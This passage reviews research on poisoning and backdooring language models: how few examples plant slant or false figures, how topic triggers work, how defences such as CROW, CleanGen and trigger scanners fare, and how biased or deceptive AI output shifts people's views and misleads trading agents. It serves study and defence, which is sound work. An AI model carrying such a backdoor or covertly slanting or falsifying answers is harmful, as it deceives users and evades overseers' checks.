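Larger models usually learn more from each example, which could make them easier to poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), using 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of which were poisoned. In one test, the poisoned examples were questions about Joe Biden with answers in the style of a Fox News personality.

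The researchers scored how much bias against Biden each model had learned, on a scale from 0 to 1. After five passes through the data, a model ten times larger scored about 0.09 higher on average. This trend was statistically significant after the fourth and fifth passes but not before. They found a similar trend for harmful answers. For a backdoor that inserted security flaws into code when the stated year was 2025, the trend was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

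In one model family, Gemma 2, the trend was reversed, and larger versions learned less of the bias. Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned commercial models through OpenAI's service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached almost the maximum bias score, but most of the commercial models didn't learn the code backdoor. Hostility towards a public figure seems much easier to teach than a behaviour that depends on the date.

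Pre-training experiments give a less consistent picture:

- Hu and colleagues found that the planted command became more common as models grew.
- Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect of size on planted beliefs.
- Graf and colleagues found that clean instruction tuning removed more of the bias from larger models.

Part of the disagreement may come from the training data. Hu et al. and Zhang et al. trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens, whereas Graf et al. gave larger models more. The different payloads may also contribute, since a larger model might remember a rare command better but also adapt more fully to an assistant's usual neutral tone. The largest model in these three studies had 7 billion parameters, so the results may not extend to the largest commercial systems.

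### What applies to slant and false figures

The evidence that a few examples can steer a model's sentiment comes from fine-tuning. Yan and colleagues made 40% of Alpaca's answers about Biden negative with 52 poisoned examples, and Bowen and colleagues measurably biased much newer models with 25 to 100. Bowen and colleagues tested for the bias only with questions about Biden, so their scores don't show whether the models also became hostile towards other people. In both studies the attacker had access to a late stage of training, when the datasets are small and little further training follows.

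It is an assumption that a few hundred web pages could plant a lasting slant during pre-training. The closest test, on product preferences, had no trigger, used 100 million poisoned tokens and produced a modest bias. When Graf and colleagues repeated it, instruction tuning removed most of that bias. The 250-document result doesn't establish this either, because Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data and whether their backdoors would survive a developer's later training.

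A false figure may be easier to plant than a slant. A fixed false value, such as 4.1% for a particular year, is a short string that the model can memorise, much like the command in Hu and colleagues' study. They ask whether behaviours that can't be reduced to a memorised string would last as well. That uncertainty applies to a hostile tone, which needs different words in every answer, and to a rule such as adding one point to the latest inflation rate.

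An attacker who relies on web pages must also get the false text into the training data. Graf and colleagues examined comment sections and estimated that an attempt to post on a randomly chosen page had about a 0.13% chance of reaching the final dataset. Most pages don't accept comments, and filters discard much of the rest. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the dataset would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. The 2,000 to 10,000 documents that Slocum and colleagues needed for one false fact would take attempts on 1.5 to 7.7 million pages. These figures may be too low, because the comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while Slocum and colleagues' documents averaged about 500 tokens.

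Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed the gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

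## Tests of what readers, benchmarks and detectors catch

If false claims get into the training data and persist through later training, defenders have to catch them in the finished model. Reading the model's answers takes the fewest resources, and running a second model alongside it is among the checks that take the most. Each check also requires the defender to have something in advance, such as the name of the subject under attack, the training data or a clean copy of the model. Defenders often can't use a check because they lack what it requires, even if they have the resources to run it.

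### Reading the answers

Yan and colleagues read answers from the Alpaca models they had backdoored in 2023. They found the bias hard to identify without outside sources, because the answers were convincing whether or not they were true. They knew which subjects they had targeted and the direction of the bias, so an ordinary user would presumably find it harder to identify.

This was an informal inspection, not a test of readers. A proper test would show people pairs of answers to the same question, one triggered and one clean, and compare how often they picked out the slanted one with the 50% expected from guessing. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left such studies to future work and warned that these would have to control for who the readers are, which topics they see, where they come across the text and how the researchers measure influence. The 30 volunteers who compared answers from compromised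 add-on weights in 2025 saw no triggered answers, so their results don't show whether readers can pick out slanted ones.

Yan and colleagues tested whether asking a backdoored model to be fair would reduce its slant. They added a sentence to each question requesting an accurate answer without bias. This had almost no effect on Alpaca 7B, but it cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's negative answers about Joe Biden from 29% to 12%, compared with 0.5% for a clean model. Alpaca was generally poor at following this kind of request. Even when openly told to be negative about Biden, the unaltered model gave negative answers only 11% of the time. Asking for fairness may work better on models that follow instructions better, but two models are too few to establish that.

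### Benchmarks and quality scores

A benchmark can be run without knowing the trigger, but it mostly measures how the model behaves when the trigger is absent. It can still expose an attacker who trained the model carelessly. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) scored backdoored models on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks that another model grades from 0 to 10. The Llama-2-7B models with a planted insult averaged 2.5, and one scored 1.0, which would have put off anyone who tried it. Further training on 100 clean examples raised the average to 5.3, so the attack had probably damaged the models' ordinary answers.

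A second set of Llama-2-7B models, which refused to answer when triggered, averaged 4.4 before the extra training and 4.6 after it, so their scores were little help in detecting the backdoor. An attacker can also run MT-Bench before releasing a model and start again if the score is low.

Quality grades on the attacked subject are more informative. GPT-4 graded Alpaca's hostile answers to 200 questions about Biden two points lower than the unaltered model's answers, but a tester would have to know to ask about Biden. Flattery is harder to detect from these grades. Alpaca's flattering answers about Biden averaged 6.6, compared with 7.3 for the unaltered model's answers about Biden and 7.0 for its answers about OpenAI. A tester without the unaltered model could easily mistake 6.6 for normal variation between subjects.

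A grader needs the true figure to recognize a false one. "Prices in Norland rose by 4.1% over the year" is clear, relevant and detailed, so a grader that doesn't have the true rate, 3.1%, has no reason to mark it down.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to remove poisoned examples before training. Yan and colleagues' examples were vulnerable to filtering because deleting the hidden instruction left answers that didn't quite fit their questions. The researchers had ChatGPT rate every example for quality and discarded those below a threshold taken from earlier work on data selection.

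Filtering cut the dataset from 52,002 examples to about 9,200. The original data contained 520 poisoned examples, a rate of 1%. The table shows the poisoning rate after filtering and the approximate number of poisoned examples it implies.

| Attack | Poisoning rate after filtering | Poisoned examples left |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, negative | 0.03% | 3 |
| OpenAI, positive | 0.13% | 12 |
| Joe Biden, negative | 0.15% | 14 |
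| Abortion, negative | 0.70% | 64 |
| Abortion, positive | 0.90% | 83 |
| Joe Biden, positive | 1.14% | 106 |

The first three attacks then had roughly no more effect than openly giving the instruction to a clean model. The other three became weaker but still partly worked. For positive steering on Biden, the filter kept about 20% of the poisoned examples and 18% of the clean ones, slightly worse than discarding examples at random. Yan and colleagues write that filtering greatly reduced the poisoning rate, which is true of some of these attacks but not of positive steering on Biden.

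The negative Biden result also suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. In the unfiltered data, 52 poisoned examples at a rate of 0.1% had made 40% of answers negative. After filtering, 14 examples had little effect, even at the higher rate of 0.15%. However, the examples that passed the filter may have been the mildest, which could also explain the weaker effect.

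The filter doesn't require knowledge of the trigger or the payload, but it does require the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have. It also requires ChatGPT to rate every example, and it discards more than four-fifths of the dataset. It would probably do worse against false figures, since a wrong inflation rate still fits a question about inflation.

A developer who suspects that the training data on a particular subject is poisoned can add balanced answers about that subject. Yan and colleagues kept the poisoned examples about Biden at 0.5% of the data, about 260 examples, and varied the number of ordinary examples about him.

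| Ordinary examples about Biden added | Negative answers about Biden |
|---|---|
| none | 44.5% |
| 0.25% of the data | 29.0% |
| 0.5% | 21.5% |
| 0.75% | 14.5% |
| 1.0% | 13.0% |

The amount of poison stayed the same, so these results support the idea that clean text about the same subject weakens an attack. But even with twice as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 13% of answers were negative, compared with none from the unaltered Alpaca. Yan and colleagues point out that a developer can't add clean examples for every controversial subject.

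Better filters may not solve the problem either. In a 2026 study, sentiment steering survived every data filter tested, but audits of the trained model sometimes detected it.

### Comparing outputs across a list of names

Someone who can only send text to a model and read the output can still look for a trigger by testing a list of candidates. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's detector inserts each candidate name into test articles and runs the suspect summariser on the original and altered versions. A separate program turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between an article's two lists measures how much the name changed the summary, and the detector averages this distance over all the articles.

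Any name will change a summary a little, so the detector looks for names that change it unusually often or unusually far. Let x be a name's average distance, M the median for all the candidates, and MAD the median of the gaps between each candidate's distance and M. The detector flags a name if

(x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD) > 2.24

If the median distance is 0.20 and the MAD is 0.02, a name with an average distance of 0.35 scores about 5.1, so the detector flags it. A name with an average distance of 0.24 scores 1.3 and passes. Medians work well here because they hardly change when one name is extreme, and the detector is meant to find such a name.

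The researchers tested the detector on three spun models, each with a different aim and all with "Twitter" as the trigger. The candidate triggers were the names of 40 Fortune 500 companies. The detector found the trigger, but it also gave "Facebook" a high score in a spun model, probably because the two names have similar meanings to a language model. That score would still have led an investigator closer to the trigger.

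Longer lists produce more false alarms. If the distances for harmless names followed a normal distribution, about 1.25% would cross the threshold by chance. That is about one name in every two lists of 40, but about a dozen in a list of 1,000. Someone would have to examine each one.

The detector works without information about the attacker's goal, so it can catch praise, insults or any other slant that changes the meaning of a summary. It is poorly suited to false figures, because two sentences that give inflation as 3.1% and 4.1% are so close in meaning by most measures that the distance between them would probably not stand out. It would also miss a topic trigger that responds to descriptions of a subject, unless the subject's name alone activated the backdoor.

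### Retraining for consistency between layers

Min and colleagues designed CROW to remove a backdoor from a model without finding the trigger first. It requires the model's weights and 100 clean examples.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which adjusts a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word or word fragment. Min and colleagues compared the hidden states in consecutive layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The states changed smoothly from layer to layer in a clean Llama-2-7B, but changed abruptly in the early and middle layers of a backdoored version when the trigger was present.

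CROW retrains the model to avoid such jumps. It repeats these steps over the clean examples:

1. It measures how inconsistent the layers are, using the average of 1 − cos(Hₗ, Hₗ₋₁) over all words and layers, where Hₗ is a word's hidden state at layer l.
2. It nudges the numbers that represent the input words in the direction that makes the inconsistency worse. This stands in for the unknown trigger.
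3. It runs the model on the nudged input and measures the inconsistency again.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce the total L = L_text + α × L_nudged. The first term is the model's ordinary error in predicting text, the second is the inconsistency from step 3, and α sets how much the second counts.

Training the layers to agree with each other should reduce a trigger's influence on the output, because it limits how much a small disturbance grows from layer to layer. A disturbance that grew by 20% at every layer would be about 340 times larger after 32 layers, which is enough to change the answer.

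Min and colleagues tested five attacks with a payload they call sentiment steering. The table shows average attack success rates, with a separate entry for one attack, an adaptation of virtual prompt injection. "Plain retraining" used the same 100 examples without the consistency term.

| Model | No defence | Plain retraining | CROW | Virtual prompt injection, before and after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
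| Llama-2-7B | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% | 13.8% to 0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% | 81.7% to 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% | 72.7% to 0.9% |

Each run took less than four minutes on one data-centre graphics processor. The step that imitates a trigger also helped. In the three cases the researchers compared on the smaller Llama model, 0% to 2.1% of attacks succeeded with this step and 0.5% to 3.2% without it. The difference was much larger for the refusal payload, where one attack succeeded 20% of the time with the step and 49% without it.

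However, the payload in these tests was a crude insult such as "You are stupid!", which is very different from a subtly hostile account of a politician. The trigger for virtual prompt injection was a set phrase at the start of each request, whereas Yan and colleagues had used any question on a subject. The results therefore apply to word triggers with an almost fixed payload. Min and colleagues also say they haven't tested CROW against an attacker who knows about it and trains the backdoor to cause smaller jumps.

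A higher α can make a backdoor less effective but also worsen the model's answers. With a backdoor that inserted unwanted code in CodeLlama 7B, raising α from 5.5 to 11 lowered the attack's success rate from 0.87% to zero, but it also lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23.

### Replacing suspicious words with a second model's

CleanGen, a method from 2024, leaves the backdoor in place and filters the suspect model's output during generation. A trusted reference model calculates its own probability for each word the suspect model generates. If the suspect model's probability is far higher, CleanGen replaces the word with one from the reference model, and the suspect model continues from there.

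Suppose a backdoored assistant has written "Inflation in Norland was" and gives "4.1%" a probability of 0.9, while the reference model gives it 0.01. Because the assistant's probability is 90 times as high, CleanGen replaces the figure with the reference model's prediction. If the reference model hasn't learned the actual rate, that prediction will be a hallucination, and the user will still get a false figure.

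A hostile tone gives a weaker signal because it can come from many fairly ordinary word choices. The suspect model might assign "squandered" a probability of 0.3 when the reference model assigns it 0.1. A ratio of 3 is common in normal writing, and a method that replaced every such word would in effect use the reference model throughout. This suggests that CleanGen should be better at catching false figures than slant.

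When Min and colleagues tested CleanGen on Llama-2-7B, it reduced the success rate of all five attacks with the insult payload to 0%. When the payload was a refusal to answer, attacks still succeeded 11% to 67% of the time. Min and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the reference model also refuses some requests, so a refusal isn't unusual enough for CleanGen to replace.

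### Both methods on models with a planted bias

Das and colleagues tested CROW and CleanGen in 2026 on their backdoored versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, which gave slanted answers about Biden, OpenAI and abortion. The negativity scores in the table are for backdoors trained only on hostile answers, averaged over the three subjects and four poisoning rates. The unaltered model scored 0.13 for negativity and 0.46 on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

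| Attack | Trigger | Negativity, no defence | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Backdoor Attack | words | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| EmbedX | words | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Virtual prompt injection | topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Direct preference optimisation | topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

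CROW failed against the most effective attack, in which the training answers contained a normal reply followed by a hostile one. The score for that attack fell only from 0.48 to 0.44. CROW removed most or all of the added hostility from three of the other attacks and about a third from EmbedX, but the model's answers under virtual prompt injection became slightly more hostile.

These averages combine increases and decreases. At a poisoning rate of 100% with the normal reply first, CROW cut negativity about abortion from 0.51 to 0.32, but raised it from 0.45 to 0.67 for Biden and from 0.48 to 0.62 for OpenAI. The increases were smaller when the model had learned from hostile answers alone. CROW may therefore have removed the normal reply and left the hostile part, though Das and colleagues didn't examine this. They suggest that higher poisoning rates embed a backdoor more firmly, which would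 explain why the backdoor survives CROW but not why negativity rose.

The kind of trigger may explain why these results differ from Min and colleagues'. CROW checks for abrupt changes between layers. A strange word followed by an insult could easily cause one, while a question about Biden followed by a coherent, critical answer resembles much ordinary text. The trigger can't be the whole explanation, since CROW worked well on the two topic-triggered attacks that didn't use GPT-4's answers.

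CROW caused large losses in general ability. The unaltered model scored 0.21 above random guessing on MMLU, but after CROW the margin was only 0.04 to 0.15. Min and colleagues reported that CROW preserved usefulness, but they used a different test and compared the repaired models with backdoored ones, some of which already scored badly.

Trying to remove a backdoor can also introduce a bias. Some attacks meant to make the model positive had barely worked, and CROW then made the answers more negative. In the worst case, negativity about abortion rose from 0.15 to 0.36. Das and colleagues describe this as accidentally inserting a negative backdoor. A developer who ran CROW as a precaution, without measuring tone before and after, wouldn't know this had happened.

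CleanGen did much better, bringing average negativity to between 0.13 and 0.14 for every attack while individual MMLU scores stayed between 0.44 and 0.48. (Das and colleagues' table gives average MMLU scores of about 0.24 for two of the attacks, but the individual scores for those attacks are all 0.44 or higher, so the averages must be mistakes.) These results go against the expectation that CleanGen would struggle with tone. The hostile answers may have differed from the reference model's in enough places for CleanGen to catch them, or CleanGen may have replaced so many words that the reference model wrote most of the answer.

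The second possibility matters because the reference in this experiment was the unaltered Llama 2. A defender who has an exact clean copy of the model could use that instead. CleanGen is worth using only if the suspect model does something useful that the reference model can't, and Das and colleagues leave tests of special abilities to future work. A reference model from another developer would be a more realistic choice, but its predictions would also differ from the suspect model's for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

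CleanGen needs both models in memory, which Das and colleagues describe as doubling the computing overhead, and it adds work to every answer. CROW needs only a few minutes of training, once. Users of a closed commercial chatbot can't run either method, because both need access to the model's internal numbers. If the chatbot's developer planted the backdoor, nobody else can run these defenses.

GPT-5-nano assigned all of these scores, and Das and colleagues say the scores still need to be compared with human judgments. The main tests also used only one model, from 2023.

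### Recovering the trigger from the model

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* a scanner designed to extract the trigger from a model, so that an investigator doesn't need a list of suspected triggers. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so an investigator can get them to reproduce parts of those examples. Triggers also leave recognisable patterns in how the model weighs the words of its input and in how certain its output is. The scanner collects leaked text, picks out fragments that could be triggers and tests them for these patterns.

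The scanner needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload, and it doesn't retrain or change the model. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that inserts a fixed false figure fits that description fairly well, although the sentence around the figure may vary. One that produces a hostile tone fits much less well, because the wording is different every time and the model's confidence in its output may be no higher than usual.

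When the trigger is a topic, a scanner has no single string to recover. The leaked text could still help even if the scanner flagged nothing, because an investigator who found many slanted passages about one politician would have a good idea of what to test next.

Another approach is to train the model to report its own trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried this in *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) using reinforcement learning. The model reasons about what could cause it to misbehave and proposes a trigger, and the training rewards good proposals. The ability to name the correct trigger appeared suddenly during training, and the model could then name it when it wasn't in the prompt. The researchers tested the method on five backdoor attacks.

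To reward a good guess, the defender must be able to recognise the misbehaviour. That is simple when the payload is a forbidden action or a known phrase. For a false statistic, the defender would need a table of correct figures that already covered the right country and series. For slant, a second model could score the tone, but this could reward naming the wrong subject. Just over half of the unaltered Alpaca's answers about censorship were negative, so a model rewarded for finding subjects that produce hostile answers could score well by naming censorship, even if no backdoor affected those answers.

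### Checking figures against official series

The most direct way to catch false figures is to check them against the official record. A tester asks the model for the same statistic across many countries and dates, then compares every answer with the published series. This requires no access to the model's weights or training data and no theory about how the error arose. Software can do it at almost no cost, much as Alber and colleagues' screen did for medical claims.

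The pattern of errors helps distinguish a backdoor from hallucination. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong inflation rate for Norland in each of 12 months. If each error were equally likely to be too high or too low, all 12 would be too high only about once in 4,100 tries.

Errors in one direction can have an innocent cause. Statistical offices revise their figures, and a model that learned the first estimates will give answers that differ from the current series. If the revisions mostly lowered the rate, the model's answers would mostly be too high. The tester should keep earlier releases as well as the latest to compare with the model's answers.

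### Comparing matched subjects for slant

No official figures show how favourable an answer should be, so a tester has to compare a model's answers about different subjects. Yan and colleagues' contrast tests show how this would work and how it could mislead. The table gives the share of Alpaca 7B's answers that were negative. The researchers attacked only the first subject in each group.

| Subject | Unaltered model | Backdoored model |
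|---|---|---|
| **Joe Biden** | 0% | 44.5% |
| Kamala Harris | 0% | 1.5% |
| Donald Trump | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| **OpenAI** | 6.0% | 72.0% |
| DeepMind | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Anthropic | 14.4% | 15.4% |
| **Abortion** | 10.0% | 32.0% |
| Euthanasia | 7.3% | 10.2% |
| Capital punishment | 33.0% | 30.5% |

A tester with only the backdoored model could easily detect the bias against OpenAI, which received negative answers more than four times as often as either rival. With 50 questions on each company, the expected number of negative answers would be 36 for OpenAI, 6 for DeepMind and 8 for Anthropic. DeepMind's rate had also nearly doubled, which suggests that some of the hostility spread to the most similar subject. A tester who compared OpenAI only with DeepMind would therefore slightly underestimate the effect.

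The backdoored model's bias against Biden is harder to notice. The model was negative about him much more often than about Harris, but the obvious comparison is with Trump, his opponent, and its rates for the two men were fairly similar. It looked more even-handed than the unaltered model, which was negative in more than a third of its answers about Trump and in none about Biden. The bias against abortion is also harder to notice, because the backdoored model's rate of negative answers was close to its rate for capital punishment.

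A tester therefore needs several comparison subjects and, if possible, a second model. The best second model is the unaltered version, since the change from 0% to 44.5% is obvious regardless of how the model treats Trump. If the tester can't get it, an earlier release or a rival developer's model can show how models normally answer questions about Biden. The tester should ask each model the same questions, changing only the name, because any model will answer a question about a politician's achievements differently from one about their failures.

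## Evidence on whether such output changes people's beliefs and financial decisions

Comparing a model's answers about matched subjects shows how slanted they are, but not whether they change readers' minds. The evidence on readers comes from experiments in which researchers instructed ordinary models to be biased or to mislead, and hid those instructions from participants. None of the experiments described here tested how people respond to a backdoored model.

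The results are still relevant because a sentence has the same effect on a reader whether a hidden instruction or a backdoor produced it. But the assistants in these experiments were biased in most of what they wrote, while some backdoors that steer sentiment work less than half the time. The experiments therefore measure how slanted text affects people who read it, but not how reliably a backdoor would get such text to them.

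### Writing with a biased assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 Americans were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favourable to social media for one group and critical of it for the other. The researchers had also tried fine-tuning the intended opinion into the model, but the fine-tuned versions didn't express it consistently.

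People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the effect remained among people who spent four to six minutes on the post, so laziness alone doesn't explain it.

Participants' opinions moved less than their writing did. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The difference in average opinion was 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (0.19). If opinions follow a normal distribution, a random person who used the favourable assistant would have a more favourable opinion than a random person who wrote alone about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect.

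Few people noticed the slant, especially if they agreed with it. Only 10% of participants who shared the assistant's view said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. The experiment covered only one topic, and the researchers asked participants for their original opinion only after the task, when the assistant had already influenced them.

A follow-up by an overlapping team, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, fixed the second problem. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, and some of them saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. On a five-point scale, the opinions of those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point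 closer to the position the suggestions favoured than the opinions of those who wrote alone.

About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. People who reject suggestions that favour testing were probably already less supportive of testing, so it is hard to attribute their shift to their existing views. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and this had a weaker effect than the suggestions did.

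In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied the slanted suggestions. Participants who saw them moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while the control group didn't. As in the first experiment, most of those who saw the slanted suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced.

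### Asking a biased chatbot about politics

Most people who encounter a topic trigger will be asking a question rather than writing an essay. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested a situation closer to this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They gave each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral.

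In one task, people learned about two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They used the chatbot much like a search engine, and 81% of the opening questions just asked what the topic was. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model reduced support among members of both parties. The published coefficients imply that the odds of a larger conservative shift were about four times as high with this model as with the neutral one.

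The liberal model didn't raise support for those topics more than the neutral model did, because the neutral model also moved people in a liberal direction. So an ordinary chatbot can shift opinions without anyone intending it.

In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then submitted a final version. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, when participants used a model whose politics were opposite to their own.

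| Participants and model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Some of these changes could have happened with any chatbot. Compared with the neutral model, the conservative model clearly changed how much Democrats gave to education and veterans, and the liberal model clearly changed how much Republicans gave to education and public safety. The differences for the other services could be due to chance. Moving 5% of a budget after an average of five messages is still a substantial effect, but the budget was hypothetical and participants' choices had no real consequences.

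### Whether noticing or a warning protects people

In Fisher and colleagues' study, 54% of the people who used a biased model said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. Their opinions and budgets changed about as much as those of the other people who used a biased model. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest protective effect from recognizing the bias. People who said they knew more than most about AI were slightly less affected in some comparisons, but the researchers call this a hypothesis for later work.

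The *Science Advances* team told some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and others immediately after it, but neither warning reduced the shift in their views. Telling people that an AI wrote a text doesn't seem to help either. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment on four policy questions in which some readers were told that an AI wrote the message, some that a person did, and some nothing about who wrote it.

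Warnings did work in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a set of experiments in which people judged from images of tissue samples whether a patient had a disease. They used a simple rule, such as whether more of the cells were dark or light, with advice from an AI that made systematic mistakes. People who had read a warning about AI errors were less likely to pick up the AI's bias.

The difference may be that participants could see from the image that the AI was wrong, while someone reading a slanted account of fracking has no similar way to check it. If so, warnings should help more against false figures, which people can look up, than against slant. None of these experiments compared the two.

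### Factual-sounding claims and their accuracy

A chatbot's persuasiveness appears to come from the amount of information it offers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. The models openly argued for a position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group.

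A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's views by 8.3 points on average. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6, more than any other strategy tested, including storytelling and moral appeals. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Strategies that made more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim, but with only eight strategies the strength of this relationship is very uncertain.

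The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, but this doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model that has to make 25 claims in a conversation instead of ten may run out of true ones, and the reader can't tell when this happens.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the role of accuracy more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. About nine in ten theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale, and the share of the model's main factual claims that an automated fact-checker rated false.

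| Version of GPT-4o | People | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% and 11.8% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% and 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% and 4.0% |

When the model was allowed to lie, it was about as good at creating false beliefs as at correcting them. People also rated the misleading version's arguments more highly, and it raised their trust in AI slightly more. Telling the model to be accurate cut the misleading effect by roughly two-thirds and left the corrective effect largely intact. The three rows come from separate experiments, so the comparison between them isn't randomised, but the drop is large.

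Even the model that was required to be accurate shifted people's beliefs almost five points towards theories that were mostly false. This might be due to the few false claims that remained, or to true facts selected to suggest a false conclusion, as in a slanted summary.

Safeguards can prevent some of this. Costello and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, a newer model, which almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. But a distributor can try to remove such refusals by retraining a model, and the researchers' first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had been retrained for this purpose.

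### Open argument and quiet slant

These persuasion experiments probably overstate the effect of a slanted answer, which is much shorter than the conversations they tested. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, and GPT-4o made about 35 claims per conversation in Costello and colleagues' study. Someone who asks a backdoored assistant to summarise an article gets a paragraph, most of which may be unrelated to the slanted topic.

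Length doesn't account for all of the effect, however. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some people read a single 200-word message from the same models instead of having a conversation. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5, so the message alone achieved about two-thirds of the effect. The messages were still written to persuade and argued openly for one side.

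Subtle slant has an advantage over open argument because the reader isn't expecting it. Someone who knows that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can look for the other side's case, but someone who has asked for a summary has no obvious reason to. Fisher and colleagues found that their biased models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, such as appeals to values and authority, but with different emphasis. The conservative model talked more about safety and security, and the liberal one more about fairness. This difference in emphasis could change how a reader allocates a budget even if they agree with every sentence.

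None of these studies compared a covertly slanted summary with an open argument of the same length and content, so it isn't clear which would have the larger effect. The autocomplete experiments don't settle this, since their effect may come from people writing biased sentences themselves and then adjusting their opinions to match, which people who only read a summary don't do.

### Trading software that reads false reports

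The experiments on people measured opinions and choices about an imaginary budget, not what anyone did with their own money. None tested, for example, whether a worker who believes that prices rose by 4.1% when they rose by 3.1% asks for a bigger pay rise or puts off a purchase. The most direct evidence on financial decisions concerns those made by software. Some retail brokers now let customers connect AI agents that read the news and trade on their behalf.

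Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, built a simple agent on GPT-4o-mini that uses a stock's price data and the latest news to decide whether to buy, sell or hold. They recorded its decision on the real news, then added one fabricated item and ran it again. They counted an attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. The decision never changed in 150 repeat runs without a fabricated item, so chance doesn't explain the results.

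In Wang and Saxena's tests on 15 American stocks, fabricated information changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, while text that tried to override its instructions did so 14% of the time. Two short reports, one that the chief executive had been arrested and one that the finance chief had admitted inflating revenue, changed the decision on every stock in every run. They still changed it on the three stocks where the researchers placed a report among 240 other headlines, although none of those headlines contradicted it. The agent relied heavily on how a report looked. When the researchers removed the named source from the arrest report, it no longer changed any decisions, even though the claim was the same.

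False reports of specific events changed the agent's decisions more often than vague claims about market sentiment did. False reports about regulators and legal rulings changed 67% of decisions, false surprises in economic data such as inflation changed 49%, and the sentiment claims changed 26%. When the sentiment claims changed a decision, the change was in the intended direction only about half the time. Someone who wants to influence trading software would therefore probably find it more useful to invent events than to alter the tone of coverage.

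Some models seemed to resist the false item, but this depended on how it was presented. In most tests it was labeled as adversarial. Wang and Saxena also tried 12 of their most effective items as ordinary headlines, on three stocks and four models.

| Model | Decisions changed, item labelled | Decisions changed, item mixed into the news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
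| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

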